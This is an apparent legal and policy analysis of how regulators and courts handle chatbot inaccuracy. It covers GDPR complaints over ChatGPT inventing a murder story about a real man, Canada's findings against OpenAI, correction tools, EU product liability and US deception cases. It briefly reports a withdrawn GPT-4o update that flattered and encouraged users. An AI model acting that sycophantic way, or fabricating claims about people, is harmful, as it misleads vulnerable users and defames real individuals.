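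OpenAI told the BBC that the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models. noyb agreed that ChatGPT had stopped calling Holmen a murderer, because it now searched the web when users asked about people. But noyb objected that the false information might still be inside the system, and argued that the GDPR covers data a company processes internally as well as data it shares. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, and to consider fining the company.

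The strength of noyb's objection depends on what remains in the model. OpenAI says its models do not store copies of the information they learn from, so there may be no record of a murder to delete. A model could still generate a similar story in response to a different prompt, and OpenAI could not easily prove that it wouldn't. There is also a preliminary dispute about whether every invented statement is personal data under the GDPR. Jansen says in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. The story about Holmen seems to qualify as personal data, since ChatGPT presented it as fact and included real details of his life.

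Neither complaint has produced a decision. The Austrian authority tried to settle the birth-date case and then concluded that it could not decide the case alone. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the case, records that the Irish regulator passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of its AI cases, still listed the complaint as pending in October 2026, almost two and a half years after noyb filed it. The murder-story complaint also went to Ireland, and noyb still listed it as pending in late November 2026.

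Another complaint was resolved, but only in a limited way. In June 2023 a person asked OpenAI for a copy of any of their personal data it had used to train its models. Dissatisfied with the reply, they complained to the Dutch authority, which passed the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) says OpenAI searched its training data for the person's verified email address and found nothing. The company explained that it had no index for finding everything about an individual, and promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training.

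The person had objected to OpenAI's first response but did not reply when the commission asked whether the final outcome was satisfactory. The commission treated the silence as agreement and signed the record in May 2025, almost two years after the original request.

### How each correction works, and where it fails

When someone in Canada asks OpenAI to correct a false statement, the company first tries to verify that the information relates to that person. It then checks whether the model produces the statement, and considers factors such as whether the person is a public figure. It asks for details that prove the error, including links to the chats. If it agrees that the statement is false, it may try to fine-tune the model, and if that does not work, it blocks the information.

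To block information, OpenAI puts the person's verified details, such as their name, on a blocklist. Filters check users' prompts and the model's answers for those details, and stop ChatGPT from responding if they find them. This can work quickly because OpenAI does not have to change the model. But a filter that checks for a name may miss a question about "the head teacher at the village school", and may block answers about other people with the same name.

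The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners thought blocking might sometimes be the only practical alternative to correction. OpenAI has since developed a more precise form of blocking for public figures, which can suppress one false detail and leave accurate ones in place. This would have solved much of the problem in the birth-date case, where OpenAI told the complainant that it could not block the date alone. At least part of the obstacle in 2024 therefore seems to have been a lack of suitable tools rather than a permanent limit of the technology.

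Verification is a harder problem. OpenAI mainly relies on identifiers such as an email address or telephone number, but a false accusation may contain only a name and a town. If OpenAI cannot link the information to the person making the request, it does not correct or block that information. It gave the regulators no figures on how often this happens. Without this requirement, a stranger could have true information about someone else removed. But a neighbour may recognise the person an answer describes even when OpenAI cannot confirm who it is.

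During the investigation, OpenAI built a tool that masks telephone numbers, addresses, private individuals' names and other identifying details in the data before training. The company also filters out the verified details of people whose erasure requests it accepts. A model trained on the filtered data is less likely to repeat an old rumour about someone, but filtering does not change models already in use.

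Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing hallucinations, because a model can invent a claim that was never in its training data. Removing a person's name also leaves the model with less true information about them. If a user then asks about that person, the model may guess unless its developer has trained it to abstain. A developer that filters more heavily should therefore retest how its model answers questions about private individuals.

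Retraining means building the model again from corrected data. noyb considers this the only way to ensure that a false output will not return, but the retrained model could still invent a new falsehood. Retraining is also too expensive to do for each complaint, so in practice people have to wait for the next model. OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 about 20 months after ChatGPT's release, and GPT-4 about 25 months after introducing it.

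Machine unlearning would avoid that wait by removing the influence of particular data from a finished model. The Canadian regulators recommended that OpenAI untrain its models on information it had collected without consent, or demonstrate why it could not. OpenAI replied that this was not currently feasible. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights repeatedly, and each adjustment depends on the earlier ones, so the effect of one web page spreads through the whole model. The company also keeps no record of which data changed which weights.

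Even if unlearning became practical, it would do little for someone like Holmen. Developers could use it to remove what a model learned from a real web page, but a made-up murder accusation may not come from any page.

Web search gives the model current pages to draw on, but it too leaves the model itself unchanged. After a correction request, OpenAI can prompt ChatGPT to search whenever someone asks about the person concerned. The company told the regulators that this effectively addresses the risk of inaccurate answers. It probably works for a politician whose date of birth appears on an official website, but much less well for a private individual. ChatGPT can also accurately repeat a false claim from a page it finds, although the link at least shows the user where the claim came from.

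The four Canadian offices found that OpenAI had not given people an adequate way to correct or delete their information in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The federal office accepted that the newer measures together provide one, on the condition that OpenAI keeps looking for better solutions where correction or full deletion is not practical. It admitted that it lacked the evidence to judge how well OpenAI decides which public figures' deletion requests to refuse.

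### What the regulators recommended and what OpenAI promised

The regulators' recommendations on accuracy were more demanding than the commitments the federal office eventually accepted.

| Recommended measure | What OpenAI had done or promised |
|---|---|
| Assess the general accuracy of personal information in ChatGPT's answers, or have a qualified third party do so | It had published test results for some newer models, and did not commit to a further assessment |
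| Tell users that level of accuracy prominently, for example in a more conspicuous permanent disclaimer | It promised to link its help article on accuracy in a blog post for Canadians and to promote the post in the media |
| Give source links systematically for personal information, and highlight any facts without a source | It had added web search, which cites sources when it is active |
| Untrain the models on information collected without consent, or show why this is impossible | It said unlearning was not feasible, retired the two older models and filtered the data for newer ones |

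The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners acknowledged that OpenAI's commitments differed "in many respects" from what they had recommended. They assessed whether the commitments served the intention behind each recommendation. For accuracy, the intention was to let users judge how far to rely on an answer.

Source links help with that. A blog post is a poor substitute for a prominent notice, because a landlord who asks ChatGPT about a tenant in 2027 is unlikely to have read a post from May 2026. The published test results are also a poor substitute, since they include little about private individuals.

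The follow-up is also weak on accuracy. OpenAI's quarterly reports to the regulators cover only its commitments. Apart from the blog post, these concern matters such as data exports, retention and the privacy of public figures' children. OpenAI could therefore fulfil them all without telling the regulators how often its current model is wrong about people.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada had reasons to settle, since a court case over two retired models could have taken years. In its news release, *Joint investigation by Canadian privacy regulators into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (2026), it presented the outcome as better protection for Canadians, and the filtering tool and retention rules support that description. But it accepted much less on accuracy than it had asked for.

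### Past breach, penalty and future compliance

Correcting an error after launch might cure the original breach, reduce the penalty, or satisfy the developer's duty from then on. A regulator can accept one of these effects without accepting the others.

In Canada, OpenAI's later improvements did not cure the breach. The federal office called the complaint "well-founded and conditionally resolved", so its finding that OpenAI broke the law stands even if the company keeps all its commitments. This makes sense because improving the model in 2026 does not help someone whom ChatGPT falsely accused in 2023.

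The answer may be different for a single error that the developer could not have foreseen. Prompt correction can be part of complying with the GDPR's accuracy principle. A developer that should have measured accuracy before release is in a worse position, because it has already missed that deadline. Even then, a regulator may choose not to rule on past compliance, as the ICO did in Snap's case.

Correction is more likely to reduce the penalty. Under Article 83 of the GDPR, authorities deciding on a fine must consider what the company did to mitigate the damage and how far it cooperated. The Canadian case involved no fine, and the regulators did not say whether OpenAI's improvements influenced that result.

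Whether a correction brings the developer into compliance from then on depends on what was wrong. The federal office accepted OpenAI's new accuracy measures, subject to conditions. Alberta and British Columbia still considered the complaint unresolved because of problems with consent, which more accurate answers cannot fix. The regulators published a conclusion on the new measures only under the federal law, so it is unclear whether the measures would satisfy the two provinces' accuracy rules.

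The duty also continues with each new version. An update can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in April 2025, and accuracy results for one model are weak evidence of its successor's accuracy. A developer that relies on correction to stay within the law would need to test each significant update, including on questions about people who have complained before.

### Later updates under the EU's new liability rules

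The European Union's Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products*, 2024) lets injured people claim compensation from manufacturers without proving fault. It covers software, including AI systems and software supplied as an online service (Pliauskaite, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, 2024). EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, a recent correction to the text clarified that it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December.

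Products released earlier stay under the old rules. But Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) says that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product under the new ones. A chatbot released in November 2026 could therefore come under the directive if it receives a major update in 2027.

Under the directive, manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they placed the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from a software update within their control, or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. A developer that controls its chatbot after release therefore remains responsible for defects its updates cause. A later, better version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

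A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product, although EU countries may restrict this defence. The defence resembles the developers' argument that some failures appear only in real use. It would be hard to apply to hallucination in general, because developers have known about the problem and published research on it for years.

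The directive does little for most people whom a chatbot describes falsely, because of the harms it covers:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, with exceptions such as the defective product itself;
- destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for professional purposes.

According to the preamble, privacy infringements, discrimination and purely economic loss do not by themselves create liability. A tenant who loses a flat because of an invented eviction would have to rely on the GDPR or national law instead. Holmen has described fear and distress, but a claimant in his position would need to show medically recognised psychological harm caused by a defect in the chatbot. The directive fits the sycophantic update better. If a chatbot encouraged a vulnerable user to act on impulse and the user was injured,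 withdrawing the update three days later would not remove the developer's liability for that injury.

### What developers learn from the outcome

The Canadian regulators published their findings almost three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI had already replaced both models by then, and it paid no penalty. In Europe, a court overturned the only fine for the release.

Suppose a company could test its chatbot's accuracy properly by delaying the release for a month, which would lose it $10 million in revenue. If it releases the chatbot untested, it expects a 20% chance of a $15 million fine three years later. The expected fine is $3 million, so a company that considers only money will skip the test. Skipping the test becomes even more attractive if the company expects regulators to waive the fine once it has improved later models, since it would probably have improved them anyway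 to keep its customers.

Real companies face other burdens. OpenAI spent three years answering the Canadian regulators' questions, built new privacy tools and still has an unresolved consent problem in three provinces. Regulators also need to give some credit for corrections, or a company that has already broken the law would have little reason to improve its product or cooperate. They could do this when setting the penalty, and give less credit to a developer that knew about a risk and chose not to measure it. A company that tested carefully but missed a rare fault would then receive a lower penalty than one that didn't test for faults.

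Regulators can also act before the harm occurs. In June 2024, Meta agreed to pause its plan to train language models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts after pressure from the Irish regulator. The Cross-Border Data Forum reports that Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, better ways to object, measures to de-identify the data and filters on the model's outputs. The regulator got these changes without fining Meta, and Meta made them before it trained on the posts, when it could still leave out the data of people who objected.

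## Can a developer's public statements about its testing be used against it?

A developer's description of its own testing can be evidence of what the company knew, and a misleading description can itself break the law. The Canadian regulators found that OpenAI had breached the accountability principle, relying on a cofounder's statement to a journalist that OpenAI released ChatGPT after "limited evaluations" suggested it was somewhat more factual than other models. OpenAI did not dispute the quotation, but argued that the regulators should not rely on it for this finding.

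### Where the remark comes from

The regulators did not name the cofounder, who was John Schulman. Heaven (2023) interviewed him and three colleagues for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, which MIT Technology Review published on 3 March 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's release.

Schulman said the team's biggest concern was factuality, "because the model likes to fabricate things". The team thought ChatGPT would be good enough to release if it did better on factuality and other safety issues than the language models already available, which included OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT and other companies' models. The team's limited evaluations suggested that it did, so OpenAI released it.

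The Canadian regulators left out some context by replacing the name InstructGPT with an ellipsis, so their readers cannot tell that OpenAI was comparing ChatGPT partly with its own earlier product. They also omitted the two preceding sentences, in which Schulman said that a developer can't wait until its system is perfect, and that beta testers had used earlier versions for a few months and liked them. Those sentences make OpenAI's preparation look somewhat better, but they do not show that the answers were true. People can like a chatbot that misleads them, as they did with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

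The regulators also introduced the quotation by saying the cofounder had been concerned about ChatGPT's "propensity to generate unwanted outputs". Schulman did not mention unwanted outputs. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the team had found some, but that GPT-3.5 produced them too. The mistake does little to weaken the evidence of what OpenAI knew, because Schulman and Agarwal both worked there, but the company's lawyers could use it to question how carefully the regulators had read the interview.

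Other parts of the interview help OpenAI more. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, said that both outside groups and everyone at OpenAI had tried to break the model, and that trusted users had given feedback through an early-access programme. But Heaven reported that the team prepared for this release just as it had for earlier ones, because it thought its earlier standard was sufficient. Agarwal said the risk "felt fine" for what OpenAI then regarded as a research preview.

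None of the four mentioned measuring accuracy about people. The magazine edited the interview for length, so Schulman may have said more about what the evaluations covered.

His account describes a comparison, which cannot replace an accuracy baseline. Suppose InstructGPT answered 50% of questions about private individuals incorrectly, and ChatGPT 45%. ChatGPT would be slightly more factual but still useless for assessing a tenant. A model with a lower error rate can also make more false statements if many more people use it, and OpenAI had offered its earlier models mainly to software developers. At these rates, a million answers from the earlier models would include 500,000 wrong ones, while ten million from ChatGPT would include 4.5 million.

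### Did the regulators treat the remark as evidence?

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners wrote in their methods section that they "did not rely on" media articles and other public material "as evidence to support" their findings. But they did use OpenAI's public statements as evidence in the ordinary sense of the word. When OpenAI objected to the use of Schulman's remark, they replied that such statements "demonstrate" that the company released ChatGPT without processes to comply with privacy law and mitigate known risks.

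The two passages are easier to reconcile if the regulators were relying on OpenAI's response rather than on the magazine. OpenAI had the chance to deny that Schulman said this and did not, so the regulators no longer needed the article to prove it. But the regulators did not give this explanation, and the missing denial would establish only what Schulman said, so they would still have to show what follows from it.

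The regulators inferred more from Schulman's remark than it supports. He was talking about tests for factuality and safety, and did not mention how long OpenAI kept personal information, how it handled complaints or whether anyone had checked the product against privacy law. A company could have limited factuality tests and still have an excellent privacy programme. The remark also shows that OpenAI did some testing, which counts in its favour.

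The finding would probably stand without the remark, because the regulators had better evidence for its main parts:

| What the regulators concluded | Their other evidence | What the remark adds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had no accuracy baseline for personal information | OpenAI confirmed, after further questions, that it had made no general assessment | A hint that its tests compared models with one another |
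| OpenAI had no retention policy for the personal information behind its models | OpenAI said during the investigation that it was still developing one | Nothing |
| OpenAI knew about the risk of false answers when it released ChatGPT | OpenAI told the regulators it was aware of the problem, and had acknowledged it publicly | A statement from someone involved that this was the team's biggest concern before the release |

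Schulman's remark matters most for the last row because it describes what the team was worried about before the release, whereas a company may acknowledge a problem that it only discovered afterwards. But PIPEDA's accountability principle does not require proof that a company knew of a particular risk. The regulators could also prove knowledge more simply from OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which warned that the chatbot sometimes wrote plausible-sounding but incorrect answers. This was an official statement made on the day of the release, so nobody could dispute its date or whether it represented the company.

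If the federal commissioner took the finding to court, the magazine quotation would be weak evidence. Courts often accept a party's admissions as evidence, but OpenAI could dispute whether an employee speaks for the company in an interview and what Schulman meant by "limited". He left OpenAI in 2024, so the company may no longer be able to have him explain his words. The commissioner would do better to ask for the evaluations, which would show how many questions the team asked, what they were about and how each model scored.

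The regulators also cited a public remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He had called ChatGPT a "black box" by nature, suggesting that even its creators do not know exactly why it behaves as it does. The regulators found that OpenAI had not made this explicit enough to the people and organisations using the chatbot. This was a fairer use of a public remark, because the regulators could compare it directly with the company's help pages.

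### Knowledge, promises and performance claims

Lawyers can use a company's statement in three ways, and they have to prove different things for each.

| Use of the statement | Example | What the other side must show |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of knowledge | "We knew the model made things up" | That the company was aware of a risk, and when |
| Deceptive promise | "We test every model thoroughly before release" | That the statement was likely to mislead customers about something important to them |
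| Performance claim that needs evidence | "Our chatbot is 98% accurate" | That the company lacked a reasonable basis for the figure when it published it |

Schulman's remark is useful mainly as proof of what OpenAI knew. He made no promise, and he did not exaggerate the evaluations, which he called limited. The remark would be more dangerous for OpenAI if the company had advertised ChatGPT as more factual than its competitors. A regulator could then ask whether evaluations that a cofounder called limited were enough to support the advertisement. In Canada, the company would have to prove that its testing was adequate and proper.

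In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone. Leaving out important information can also be deceptive, so a company may still violate the ban if it advertises a product's strengths but omits its known faults.

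Under the rule on substantiation, a company must have a reasonable basis for a claim before making it. How much evidence it needs depends on factors such as the type of product, the cost of testing, the harm if the claim is false and what experts in the field would expect. If the company says that tests prove its claim, it must have those tests. Favourable results obtained later may justify repeating the claim, but they do not excuse the original one.

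The requirement that developers substantiate their public claims is the closest thing in American consumer law to a duty to test before release, but it applies only to developers that make such claims.

Vague praise is harder to challenge than a specific claim. Courts often treat statements such as "the best chatbot in the world" as puffery, meaning exaggeration that no reasonable customer would take as fact. They may treat "safety is core to our mission" the same way. The statement "outside experts tested this model for three months" is not puffery, because a court can check whether it is true.

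### A claimed 98% and a tested 53%

The FTC applied these rules to Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised the tool as 98% accurate, but according to the FTC's complaint, announced in April 2025, independent testing found that it was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose writing.

The two figures differ so much partly because of the kind of writing involved. The FTC alleged that the model behind the tool had been trained to classify academic text, although Workado said it had used a wider range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. A company that tests a product on one kind of material cannot assume the result applies to another. The 3% hallucination rate that OpenAI cited to the Canadian regulators came from summarising documents, so OpenAI would have made the same mistake if it had advertised that rate as a measure of accuracy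 about people.

Workado settled, and the FTC made the order final in August 2025. The company may not make claims about the effectiveness of such products unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must also keep that evidence, notify customers and report its compliance to the FTC. The order imposed no fine. Workado's tool classified text rather than generating it, but the FTC's reasoning would apply equally to a chatbot's advertised accuracy.

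Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI system that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for medical staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, said his office's investigation had found that such figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety.

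Unlike the FTC, Texas did not publish a competing test result, so nobody outside the case can say how far off the claim was. A rate below one severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries would have been very hard to establish. To show it with 95% confidence, a company would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe hallucinations. If a clinician took five minutes to check each summary against the patient's record, this would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one full-time employee. A company could use automated checks instead, but it would need evidence that they reliably caught severe errors.

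Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. In the settlement, it agreed that if it advertises accuracy measures, it will either explain what they mean and how it calculates them or have an independent auditor check its claims. It also agreed to tell customers about harmful uses of its products that it knows or should know about. Explaining the measures is particularly important for the word "severe". A summary that invents a minor symptom might not count as a severe error, and a hospital cannot interpret a rate of severe errors without knowing how the company defines them.

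Both cases ended in settlements, so neither set a precedent about how much testing a developer needs. They do show that regulators will act on a precise accuracy figure without first finding a customer harmed by the error. Both companies were relatively small, and each case centred on a headline accuracy claim for one product. A case against a large developer that publishes dozens of test results, each with its own conditions, would be more complicated.

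### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier called it the first state-led lawsuit against the company. According to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI knowingly released ChatGPT and marketed it aggressively while concealing serious risks. Much of the suit concerns children, self-harm and violence, but it also challenges OpenAI's statements about reliability and testing.

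Florida Attorney General Uthmeier's *Complaint* (2026) uses an unusual amount of public material. It alleges facts "upon personal knowledge as to all public statements made by the Defendants", and everything else "upon information and belief". A lawyer can have personal knowledge that a statement appeared on OpenAI's website by reading it there. But that only establishes that OpenAI made the statement. The state must still prove that it was misleading, or that it shows what the company knew.

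Florida quotes the *GPT-4 Technical Report* to argue that OpenAI has known for years that its product could advise people on dangerous acts. OpenAI wrote in the 2023 report that the model, when given unsafe input, might generate undesirable content "such as giving advice on committing crimes". Florida's quotation leaves out a passage in which OpenAI explains that it uses human feedback to improve the model's behaviour and that problems can remain afterwards. The full passage helps both sides, since it shows that OpenAI tried to reduce the risk and knew it had not removed it.

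This evidence complicates the claim of concealment, because OpenAI published the warning in a report that anyone could download. Florida would presumably answer that a parent deciding whether to let a child use ChatGPT does not read technical reports, and point to OpenAI's advertisements. The state alleges that several of them, which showed ChatGPT helping to run farms and manage people's health, did not mention that it can be wrong. A court might accept that a company had disclosed a risk to researchers and still misled its customers.

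Florida also relies on remarks about GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The state alleges that OpenAI brought the launch forward to beat Google by a day and replaced months of necessary testing with a one-week evaluation. It says Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. It quotes an employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process," and says the team responsible for evaluating catastrophic risks later admitted the testing had been "squeezed". OpenAI told the Washington Post in 2024 that it had not cut corners on safety, although the launch had been stressful for its teams.

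These quotations are weaker evidence than the technical report. The Florida Attorney General cites a Futurism article for the employee's comment, which OpenAI did not publish, so it does not fit easily among the public statements that the state pleads on personal knowledge. The state would need testimony or internal records to show what the team tested that week, what it left out and whether more time would have revealed a relevant fault. The evaluation also concerned catastrophic risks, so even a much longer evaluation might not have measured how often GPT-4o invented facts about people.

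The alleged rush could still matter to the claim that OpenAI made deceptive promises. The state accuses it of "falsely representing that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing", and contrasts its published Preparedness Framework with what employees described. A company that voluntarily publishes a testing procedure lets the public check its conduct against that procedure. If it promises outside auditors for certain models and then releases one without them, a regulator can prove that it broke the promise without deciding how much testing is enough in general.

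The performance claims cited in the complaint vary in how easily a court could test them. Altman compared GPT-5 to a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", which OpenAI could defend as puffery. The company also wrote that its ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on realistic data-science tasks. That is a factual claim, and OpenAI would need to have had evidence for it before publishing it.

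To show that ChatGPT is unreliable, Florida cites an international study in which AI assistants made errors in about 45% of answers about the news. The study covered several companies' assistants and did not test data science, so it cannot disprove OpenAI's claim about its agent. It is more relevant to the general impression of reliability that the state says OpenAI's advertising creates.

Public statements could also affect the size of any penalty. Florida law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. OpenAI's descriptions of its models' faults could therefore help prove both that an advertisement was misleading and that the company should have realised this.

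Claims Journal (2026) reported that OpenAI defended its safety measures by pointing to safeguards for young users, including a "more protective experience" and tools for parents. This defense responds to the allegations about children but not to those about accuracy or the GPT-4o evaluation.

Breckenridge (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, reported in July that Florida wanted to return the case to the state court in Highlands County, where it had filed the suit. The federal judge agreed in September, according to Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI misled anyone.

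On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reports that the state wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy. In the motion, the state's lawyers used the company's support for slowing AI development against it, writing, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." Uthmeier said that if Altman had meant what he said about slowing down, he could join the request.

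Altman's statements may be good evidence that he considers the risks serious, but they do little to show that OpenAI agrees to this injunction or that its existing safeguards break Florida law. An executive can support rules that slow every developer and still oppose an order that stops only one, because competitors would continue.

### More states and the FTC

Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Their claims, like Florida's, are allegations that the company can contest. Lawsuits in several states could still constrain a developer's marketing, because one national advertisement may have to satisfy many consumer-protection laws. Each state would have to prove its own case, and courts could reach different conclusions about the same statement.

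The FTC also sent demands for information to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, and these reportedly cover marketing materials. An investigation is not a finding that either company did anything wrong. But the agency would need marketing materials for a deception or substantiation case, and internal test results from the same dates would help it check whether a company's published claims matched what the company knew at the time.

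In a demand published by the Washington Post in July 2023, the FTC asked OpenAI how it dealt with ChatGPT's potential to generate false or disparaging statements about individuals. It also asked for any research on how well consumers understood the accuracy of the chatbot's answers. Canadian regulators were asking similar questions at the time, but the FTC would have to assess any answer under the law on unfair or deceptive practices.

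### False statements under California's SB 53

California's SB 53 separately bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their own published safety frameworks. The ban does not cover statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the civil penalties.

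The rule requires a developer to describe its framework truthfully, even if the framework sounds voluntary. Suppose a large developer's framework requires six weeks of testing for biological risks, and the developer tests for one week but announces that it followed the framework. The attorney general could rely on that discrepancy without proving that the model is dangerous. If the developer instead claimed that its chatbot makes false statements about private individuals only 1% of the time, when its own tests found 12%, SB 53 would not apply because the claim is unrelated to catastrophic risk. The state would have to use its general consumer-protection laws.

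Whether a developer has broken its own framework may depend on how the framework is worded. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an organisation that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law, and that the safeguards were needed only if such a model also had a further capability, which it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had. The complaint was not an enforcement action. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith could protect a developer whose framework really is ambiguous, which gives developers some reason to write frameworks loosely.

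### Will companies say less?

Schulman chose to tell a journalist that OpenAI's evaluations were limited. If regulators quote such remarks in findings against a company, its lawyers may tell staff to avoid interviews, and the public will learn less about how companies decide to release their models. Companies could also disclose less in technical reports. Florida cites OpenAI's warning about GPT-4, and its later explanation of what led to GPT-4o's sycophantic behaviour, as evidence against it, and would have had less to quote if OpenAI had published neither.

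American courts generally do not let a plaintiff prove a company's earlier fault by showing that it later made a product safer, partly because companies might otherwise be slower to fix problems. Many courts do not extend that protection to a company's own analysis of what went wrong. A developer that quietly corrects a chatbot may therefore face less legal risk than one that corrects it and publishes a frank explanation.

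This effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the interviews that companies refuse. Companies also have other reasons for secrecy. In the same technical report that Florida quotes, OpenAI declined to describe GPT-4's training data and methods, citing competition and safety. Better legal protection for candid statements would not have addressed the concern about competition.

Candour can also protect a company. OpenAI won the Georgia defamation case partly because it had repeatedly warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. A developer that plainly tells customers its tests were limited is harder to accuse of deceiving them about the testing. The benefit depends on who hears the warning and when. Schulman's explanation reached readers of a technology magazine three months after the release, too late for people who had already relied on ChatGPT.

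Mandatory disclosure would reduce a developer's incentive to stay silent, because the developer would have to report its tests whether or not the results were favorable. The Canadian investigation supports this argument, since the most damaging fact about accuracy, the missing assessment, came from OpenAI's reply to the regulators' questions. The regulators would have learned this even if Schulman had never given the interview.

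Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act requires a developer to publish how often its chatbot is wrong about private individuals. A developer worried about lawsuits could leave a test such as PersonQA out of its next system card, or stop running it. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to require developers both to run such a test and to publish the results.

Until they do, regulators can limit the damage to candour by treating an interview as a reason to request the underlying records and basing their findings on those records. They can also quote the speaker in full, let the company respond, and count early warnings to customers in its favour. They should be strictest when a company admits a weakness to specialists but advertises the opposite to everyone else.
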